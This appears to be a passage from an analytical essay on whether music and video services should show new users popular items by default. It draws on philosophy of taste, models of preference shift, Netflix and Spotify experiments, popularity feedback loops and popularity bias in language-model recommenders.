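In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone who has experienced both decidedly prefers. Applied to music, his test would use the preferences of listeners who know both kinds instead of a count of everyone's plays. It would support a popular song if those listeners also preferred it to the alternatives. But they may disagree, and people who know opera well have often sought it out because it suited them, so their preference may not hold for the boy.

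The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen would see a further problem if the boy simply adopted the experts' verdict. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, he compares appreciating art to playing a game. Players try to win, but the point is to play. Likewise, people who appreciate art try to judge it correctly, but the value is mainly in looking, listening and interpreting. Someone who takes the judgement from an expert skips that activity, like someone who looks up the answer to a puzzle.

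Nguyen distinguishes between the demand that people experience a work for themselves before judging it and the demand that they reach the judgement through their own abilities. His example of someone who meets only the first is Brandon, who visits museums with an audio tour. Brandon looks at every painting the tour mentions, notices each detail it points out and accepts its verdict only when he can see the qualities for himself. But he never looks for anything else, and he approaches all art this way. Nguyen thinks that an audio tour is a fine way to begin, but that Brandon's aesthetic life goes wrong because he never moves beyond it.

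This argument doesn't favour popular songs over obscure ones. The boy could passively accept the hits page or the mixed page, or explore from either. If autonomy matters, the service should give him real comparisons to make, tell him why a song is on the page, and make it easy to look beyond its suggestions. Play counts beside the songs might get in the way if he treated them as settling which songs are good. The hard choices that stabilised preferences fastest in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment also require more of the chooser's own judgement, which is another reason to offer them.

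Someone who only wants music to run to could fairly say that Nguyen's ideal isn't for her, since she isn't trying to appreciate anything. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommenders affect people's capacity for a related ideal, being true to oneself. That ideal gives little guidance at the boy's first visit, because he doesn't yet have settled musical tastes to be true to.

### When the default forms the taste

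Several of these standards judge a first page partly by how the boy reacts later, but the page itself may influence that reaction. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) calls predictions "performative" if they steer the world toward certain outcomes. If a service predicts that newcomers will like hits, plays them hits for a year and finds that they do, the prediction may have come true because the service acted on it.

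Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show how far this could go. As in matrix factorisation, a vector *p* represents a person's taste and a vector *q* represents an item. Both have length 1, so her liking for the item, *p · q*, lies between −1 and 1. After each recommendation, her taste changes to

*p* + η(*p · q*)*q*

which the model then rescales to length 1. The number η, the step size, represents how impressionable she is. If she likes the item, her taste turns toward it, and if she dislikes it, her taste turns away. A stronger reaction has a larger effect.

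Suppose a service recommends the same item every time. Dean and Morgenstern prove that her taste converges on the item if she liked it even slightly at first, and on its exact opposite if she disliked it. After *t* recommendations, her liking satisfies

1/(*pₜ · q*)² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2*t*) × [1/(*p*₀ *· q*)² − 1]

With η at 0.2, a good match and a poor one develop like this:

| Times recommended | Good match | Poor match |
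|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Across a thousand recommendations, her liking would average about 0.998 for the good match and 0.990 for the poor one. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall from perfect liking stays below a fixed limit no matter how long the service runs. A service only needs to learn whether she leans toward or away from an item to get excellent ratings in the long run. So high satisfaction after a year is almost no evidence that the service chose well at the start.

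If the system recommends the same hit to everyone, the model predicts that people who slightly liked it will come to love it and people who slightly disliked it will come to hate it. If the system instead recommends the item nearest to each person's taste, people with somewhat different tastes converge on the same few items, a loss of variety that Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

Another proposed goal is to keep people's tastes as they were. Repeatedly recommending one item fails, even if it is the closest to a person's taste, because it gradually pulls their taste toward that item. A random mixture can work if the catalogue is rich enough and people become less impressionable over time. For example, someone whose taste lies halfway between two similar songs should get each of them half the time. This rule is attractive for the jazz listener but doesn't help with the boy, who has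 no original taste to preserve.

The model can't quite represent him. Because *p* always has length 1, everyone in the model has a definite taste, and someone wholly indifferent to an item never changes, however often she hears it. The model applies to him only once he has begun to react. In the version where people become less impressionable, the first few songs after that would influence him most.

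Dean and Morgenstern took their update rule from research on how opinions polarise, not from measurements of musical taste. The rule leaves out boredom, although they cite evidence that people soon tire of very similar recommendations. A boy who has heard the same hit twenty times may well be sick of it, and that works against convergence.

### Evidence that recommendations change tastes

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* notes that experiments on real platforms have short observation periods and must work within the platforms' policies, which makes changes in taste hard to detect. Simulations can run longer, but their results depend on their assumptions. In the *SimUSER* experiment with simulated viewers, the higher ratings for action and horror appeared mainly after more than twenty pages of recommendations, and very different genres tended to get lower ratings. This resembles the way people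 often come to like things through repeated exposure, but the language model may be reproducing descriptions of that effect in its training data.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a randomised field experiment on a live platform, found that a temporary campaign for a social good left people more engaged after it ended. The evidence suggested that this happened because the recommender had learned from what people did during the campaign and changed their feeds accordingly, not simply because of persuasion or novelty.

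A default can therefore produce evidence that seems to justify it without changing anyone's taste. The service may infer that the boy is a pop fan from plays that its own page prompted, even though he still likes folk music as much as he would have otherwise. That error is easier to correct than a change in his taste, because the service only has to offer him folk songs and see whether he plays them.

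A recommender trained to maximise engagement over months can score better by changing users' preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns of this incentive and adds that systems that optimise for the short term can also shift preferences in undesirable ways. It recommends estimating the shifts in advance and training systems to avoid the undesirable ones, but for a user without settled tastes, someone first has to decide which shifts are undesirable.

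A service could partly avoid this circularity with a version of Mill's test. It would randomly assign newcomers to the hits page or the mixed page. A year later, it would let each group hear the other's music for long enough to get used to it. If many people who started with hits switched and few switched the other way, that would be some evidence for the mixed page, because both groups would know both kinds of music. If nearly everyone stayed with the music they started with, the test would show that the starting page mattered a great deal, but not which page was better.

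### Friends, radio and schools

Nobody develops tastes without outside influence. A friend lends an album, a radio station plays the same forty songs all week, or a music teacher has the class sing folk songs. Influencing taste is therefore not, alone, an objection to recommenders.

One difference is motive. *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* describes recommenders as optimised for things like engagement, retention and revenue. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (2022) argues that because those who pay for recommendations want sales or advertising revenue, we shouldn't be surprised if algorithms favour lucrative preferences. A friend or a teacher usually has no such interest, but commercial radio does, so the profit motive can't be the only thing that distinguishes a recommender.

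Radio plays the same songs to everyone and can't detect when one listener turns it off. A recommender adjusts to each person's reactions, then adjusts again to their reactions to the new songs, creating a tight feedback loop. A popularity default is closer to radio, as long as it is the same for everyone. Friends adjust too, but they know a listener in other ways, can ask him what he thought of a song, and have tastes of their own that don't change whenever he skips something.

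A friend's influence is also easier to recognise than a recommender system's. 4TU.Ethics' *The Baptism of "Recommender Systems"* (2026) traces the term to 1997, when Paul Resnick and Hal Varian used it to introduce a set of articles. The essay argues that the name suggests a trusted adviser and plays down the systems' power to shape preferences. The boy knows his cousin loves heavy metal and can discount her advice accordingly, but he probably doesn't know what the first page of a music service is designed to achieve.

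Perhaps the most important difference is how many influences he has. His cousin, his teacher and the local radio station are unlikely to agree, so he can weigh one's suggestions against another's. That check is much weaker if he finds nearly all his music through a single service. A popular default then gives him songs to discuss with his classmates, but it also repeats what they and the radio already play him. If he later wants to start again, it would help to have a choice of starting points. TikTok's "Refresh" option, for instance, leads back to popular videos.

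## What happens when popular defaults are replaced

A service that stops showing everyone the same hits might lose people who wanted something familiar. It might also keep people who never liked the hits, and spread its audience over more titles. Netflix and Spotify have measured some of these effects on their own users, but both companies already knew something about most of those users' tastes.

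### Netflix with simpler recommendations

Zielnicki and colleagues used their model of daily viewing choices to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. The model gives each title a larger weight the more a user is inclined to watch it. Watching nothing on Netflix on a given day has a weight of 1. Recommending a title multiplies its weight. The chance that the user watches something is the sum of all the titles' weights, divided by that sum plus 1.

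Suppose, as a made-up example, that a catalogue has only a hit and a niche drama, and that recommending either one triples its weight. The hit has a weight of 0.10 for everyone. The drama has a weight of 0.30 for fans of its genre and 0.02 for other viewers. The chances of watching something are then:

| | No recommendation | Hit recommended | Drama recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans of the genre | 29% | 38% | 50% |
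| Other viewers | 11% | 24% | 14% |

If the service can recognise the fans, it should recommend the drama to them and the hit to everyone else. If it can't, and one viewer in ten is a fan, it does better by recommending the hit to everyone. That gets 26% of people to watch something, compared with 17% if it recommends the drama to everyone.

Zielnicki and colleagues did this kind of calculation for Netflix's American users and its roughly 7,000 titles. They replaced each user's recommendations with the same number of unwatched titles chosen in another way. "Engagement" here means the chance that a user plays anything on a given day.

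| Replacement for the current recommender | Engagement | Sum of squared viewing shares | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles picked at random | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The same most-watched titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

The gap between the first two rows is the closest measure of what popularity adds when a service doesn't personalize its recommendations. If engagement is 100 under the current system, it is 84 with random titles and 88 with popular ones, so popular titles produce about 5% more engagement than random ones. The 12% loss from switching to popular titles is a poor guide to what newcomers lose from a popularity default, because much of it comes from discarding what Netflix knows about established members.

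The gap between popular and random titles could well be larger for newcomers, because their popular list still includes the hits they most want to see. An established member's list contains only hits she has so far passed over. The model also assumes people would follow random recommendations as readily as Netflix's current ones. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge that people would probably trust a worse system less, so the true losses are likely to be bigger.

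Random titles are also a weak baseline. The study didn't test an editor's page, a questionnaire or a list of popular titles from different genres, which are the alternatives a service would seriously consider. It also didn't test an empty homepage, which differs from random titles because even random recommendations prompt some viewing.

The sum of squared shares measures how concentrated viewing is on a few titles. If 100 titles each had 1% of viewing, the sum would be 0.01. Raising the sum by 42.5% would make viewing as concentrated as if 70 titles shared it equally. The Gini coefficient hardly changes because it compares every title with every other, and most of the 7,000 titles have tiny audiences under any system.

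Random recommendations, by contrast, barely spread viewing out. The model includes what people find by searching, so popular titles stay popular even if the homepage doesn't favour them. Matrix factorisation concentrates viewing almost as much as the popularity ranking does, although it gives each user a different list. Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version, so a better one might concentrate viewing less. Still, a service can't assume that personalisation alone will spread its audience over more titles.

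### An experiment with improving algorithms

The experiment by Aridor and colleagues measured real viewing instead of predicting it. For 60 days from February to April 2025, Netflix kept one group of subscribers on the recommender as it was at the start and gave another group every update. The groups totaled 8.56 million people. The updates were routine changes, such as new ways of training the models and new weights for actions like finishing a title. None of them aimed to promote less popular titles.

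The researchers called the most-played 5% of titles superstars, the next 45% the middle, and the remaining half the long tail. The updated system recommended fewer superstars and more titles from the middle. Concentration, again measured by the sum of squared shares, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. The long tail hardly gained, so viewers whose favourites were in it probably noticed little improvement.

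People also watched slightly more:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Hours of viewing | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end, on the first day | +1.3% |
| Titles given a thumbs up | +0.57% |

For someone who watches two hours a day, 0.37% is about 27 seconds. But the effects held steady or grew over the 60 days, and they came from only two months of updates.

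It is less clear whether people liked the titles they watched any better. They finished more titles and gave more thumbs up, but the share of titles they watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share that got a thumbs up. The shares watched for at least 15 or 45 minutes didn't change measurably.

These averages can fall even if nobody is worse off. Suppose a viewer finishes eight of the ten titles she starts, and better recommendations persuade her to try an eleventh, which she has a 60% chance of finishing. She now finishes 8.6 titles on average instead of 8, but her completion rate drops from 80% to 78%. Aridor and colleagues found that the more titles people play, the less they tend to like them. When the researchers tried to allow for this, they couldn't establish whether the new recommendations were better or worse matches than the old ones.

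The experiment shows that a service can move people away from hits without reducing viewing. Viewing increased, but the updates changed many things at once, so the move away from hits may not have been the cause. In the researchers' Bayesian explanation, recommendations shift toward moderately popular titles because the system gets better at detecting who wants which title. A manager who moved the hits further down the page without knowing any more about viewers might see viewing fall.

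Both groups received personalised recommendations throughout, and most subscribers had a viewing history. The result is therefore better evidence about when to stop relying on popularity than about what to show new subscribers on their first day.

All six researchers behind the experiment worked for Netflix at the time. Of the six behind the choice model, five were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor. Netflix benefits from findings that its recommendations are valuable and don't deprive smaller titles of viewers. Random assignment makes the experiment's comparison fair, but it doesn't affect which outcomes the company chooses to study and publish.

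Engagement is also an imperfect measure of welfare. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about consumer welfare because recommendations can increase viewing in several ways, some of which benefit viewers more than others.

### Variety for one person and variety across people

When people say that popular defaults reduce diversity, they may mean that each person sees a narrow range of things, that everyone sees the same things, or that a few items get most of the plays. These can change in different directions. Suppose four listeners choose among four podcasts, A to D, and each divides her time equally among the podcasts she plays:

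| What the four listeners play | Variety for each listener | Differences between listeners | Sum of squared shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plays A, one B, one C and one D | One podcast | Complete | 0.25 |
| Everyone plays A and B | Two podcasts | None | 0.50 |
| Everyone plays all four | Four podcasts | None | 0.25 |

Moving from the first row to the second gives each listener more variety but makes all the listeners alike. Concentration is the same in the first and third rows, even though listeners have nothing in common in the first and everything in common in the third.

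*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) measured all three kinds of diversity on Spotify. The experiment covered 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, they saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. In one group, the row contained the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country. In the other, a model chose ten podcasts for each person based on their music history and the same kinds of demographic information.

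The personalised row increased podcast plays by 28.9%, from about 7.7 to 9.9 per hundred people. Most people in both groups played none. The increase came from more people trying a podcast, since those who would have tried one anyway played slightly fewer.

Personalisation also made people's listening less alike. The difference between a typical listener's mix of categories, such as comedy or news, and the average mix rose by 6.0%. Plays were spread more evenly over the 1,000 most-played podcasts (the Gini coefficient fell from 0.692 to 0.642). Personalisation led more people to listen than a popular list did, but among those who played any podcasts, the variety of categories each person heard was 11.5% lower.

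The result about individual variety is the weakest of these. The personalised row attracted more people, so the two groups contained different kinds of listeners. Holtz and colleagues adjusted for this and still found less individual variety among people who would have listened either way.

A larger problem is that Holtz and colleagues measured variety by the category labels podcast makers choose. When a podcast had several labels, they divided each play among them. Under their entropy measure, someone who plays one show with four labels scores 1.39, while someone who plays two shows with one label each, in different categories, scores 0.69. If the personalised podcasts tended to have fewer labels than the popular ones, measured variety would fall even if people listened just as widely. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the difference arose this way.

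Other experiments have had mixed results on individual variety. The algorithm on the German news site narrowed the range of topics people read, in line with the Spotify result. Holtz and colleagues discuss a 2019 experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which recommendations left individual variety the same or increased it but concentrated sales on fewer products. That experiment used a different algorithm and measured products instead of categories.

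Less variety could reduce satisfaction in the long run. In an observational study that Holtz and colleagues cite, Spotify users with more diverse listening were less likely to leave the service. But people who love music might both listen more widely and stay longer, so diverse listening may not be the reason they stay.

The effects of Spotify's experiment faded quickly once it ended. This is some evidence that two weeks of recommendations don't create lasting tastes, even in people new to podcasts. But Spotify removed the row for a few weeks and then gave everyone the personalised version, so the experiment can't show what would have happened to people who got only popular podcasts for a year.

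### How popular items become more popular

A popularity default could have effects over years that don't appear in a two-week or two-month test, because the plays it prompts are added to the play counts it uses to rank content. Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, describe this loop with a simple model. Customers arrive one at a time and each buys one of two products, white or black. Without recommendations, 70% would choose white. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more, and half the customers buy the recommended product regardless of which they would have chosen themselves.

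Sales start level, so the shop picks its first recommendation at random. Once white is ahead, 85% of customers buy it: the half who follow the recommendation and 70% of the rest. These purchases increase white's lead, so the shop keeps recommending it. But if black happens to get ahead early, only 35% of customers buy white, because half now follow the recommendation to buy black. Black can then stay ahead permanently, although most customers would have preferred white.

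The model gives the possible long-run results and their probabilities:

| Would choose white unprompted | Follow the recommendation | White's long-run share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 93% |
| 60% | 25% | 70% (probability 81%) or 45% (19%) |
| 70% | 50% | 85% (probability 73%) or 35% (27%) |
| 55% | 75% | 89% (probability 52%) or 14% (48%) |

The more often people follow recommendations, the more early luck affects which product dominates. In the last row, the outcome is nearly random. People without clear tastes probably follow recommendations more often than others do, since they have less reason to choose anything else. What a service shows them can therefore influence which items become popular with everyone.

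The shop in this model never stops recommending the leader, and its customers never talk to one another or get tired of a product. Real markets have more ways to correct a bad start. Fleder and Hosanagar also ran a more realistic simulation, in which 50 customers chose among 50 products. Each customer had her own tastes and knew only some of the products. A recommendation made her aware of a product and also made her temporarily more likely to buy it. The Gini coefficient of sales depended on what the system recommended:

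| Recommendation | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| The product most popular among similar customers | 0.81 |
| The same, but with a penalty for overall popularity | 0.74 |
| The product with median sales | 0.61 |
| A list of the five best-sellers | 0.85 |

In the simulation, personalised recommendations made sales more concentrated than no recommendations did, but less concentrated than a best-seller list did. This removes much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Spotify found that personalised recommendations spread plays more widely than a popular list did, as the simulation would predict. Estimates for Netflix imply that matrix factorisation makes viewing about 41% more concentrated than recommending random titles would, which fits the prediction that older personalised systems favour popular items. Whether personalisation increases or reduces concentration depends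 on the algorithm and on what it replaces.

The simulation also reproduced the split between individual and overall diversity. With the penalty for popularity, each customer bought an average of 1.83 different products instead of 1.67, but total sales still became slightly more concentrated because customers often discovered the same products.

The effect on satisfaction depended on how strongly the recommendations pushed people. Customers chose products closer to their tastes when the recommendations mainly informed them about products, but bought products that suited them less well than their usual choices would have when the recommendations were hard to ignore. Fleder and Hosanagar add that this calculation leaves out some benefits of popular recommendations, such as saving people time and giving them films to discuss with friends.

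### When dissatisfied users leave

The loop can also change who uses a service. In a model by Shashidhar and colleagues, badly served users drift away and the system learns from those who stay. The departures can start late. In one simulation, two equally large groups each began with a 50% chance of turning up at any given time. The recommender served both well enough at first that both chances rose, but the first group's rose faster. When the chances reached about 60% and 51%, the first group was supplying so much of the data that the second group's recommendations became too poor to keep its members. They came less and less often until they had all left. An experiment that ended while both chances were still rising would have found that both groups were doing well.

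Average results can hide these departures. In Haupt's example at a noise level of 1, 81% of all users get an item they like. If a quarter of the majority and half of the minority leave, the figure rises to 86% among those who remain. The majority's success rate increases by only about two percentage points and the minority's falls, so most of the improvement comes from losing people who were often disappointed. A service that tests a new default should keep counting everyone who started the test, including those who have left.

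In the music logs that Shashidhar and colleagues studied, listeners who later left tended to click on songs further down their recommendation lists. Such clicks are a possible warning sign, since they may mean that the songs at the top didn't suit the listener.

### Users with little or no history

Neither Netflix study reports results for new members separately. The people in Spotify's experiment were closer to new members because they hadn't used Spotify for podcasts before, but Spotify knew what music they played. The woman who has listened to jazz for thirty years could get podcasts that suit her on her first day if she had played her jazz on Spotify. If her account were empty, she would get the podcasts that are popular among women her age in her country.

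The experiment therefore supports using evidence from a related field before falling back on popularity, but it doesn't show what to do when there is no such evidence. Its popular list used people's age, gender and country, but this may not have made it much better than a general list. *Combating data scarcity in recommendation services* suggests that demographic facts reveal little about people's finer tastes in films.

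Tests on old data do cover users with no history, but they favour popular films because those are the ones people have mostly seen. Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii say popularity won their test partly because their popularity list could draw on every film, while their personalised method could only reorder another program's shortlist and so could not recommend a suitable film that the shortlist had missed. A better shortlist might close some of the gap, so the result partly reflects the design of one system.

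In the experiment on the German news site, the editor beat the algorithm with the readers the site had the least data about. This is evidence from a live site against one kind of popularity default, though it may not carry over from news to films or music.

People who switch personalisation off are another group whose history a service can't use. Comparing them with other users wouldn't show how popular recommendations affect satisfaction, because people who refuse profiling may differ from others in many ways. A fair test would randomly assign people who had already switched personalisation off to see popular items, an editor's selection or an empty page.

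### What chat assistants suggest

People can also ask a chat assistant what film to watch. If they don't mention their tastes, the assistant's language model has to rely on what it learned in training. Well-known films probably appear far more often in its training text than obscure ones, so it may favour popular titles even if nobody designed it to.

*Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) describes two ways a language model used for recommendation can come to favor popular items. If developers train the model further on recommendation data, it may learn the popularity patterns in those data. Even without this further training, it still relies on associations with popularity from its original training.

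Language models used as recommenders appear to favor popular items, though possibly less than traditional recommenders do. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compared models' correct and incorrect predictions for popular and less popular items, and concluded that the models have a popularity bias. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which recommenders built on language models had less popularity bias than traditional ones, and careful prompts reduced it further.

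This research mostly concerns models that receive a description of what a user has watched or bought. It doesn't measure what an assistant suggests to someone who has stated no taste. Researchers could find out by repeating a request that states no preferences and recording how popular the suggested films are and how often the same ones appear. Their measure of popularity would matter, because an assistant's default probably depends on how much people have written about a film. It might suggest one that critics have discussed for decades over one that more people have watched.
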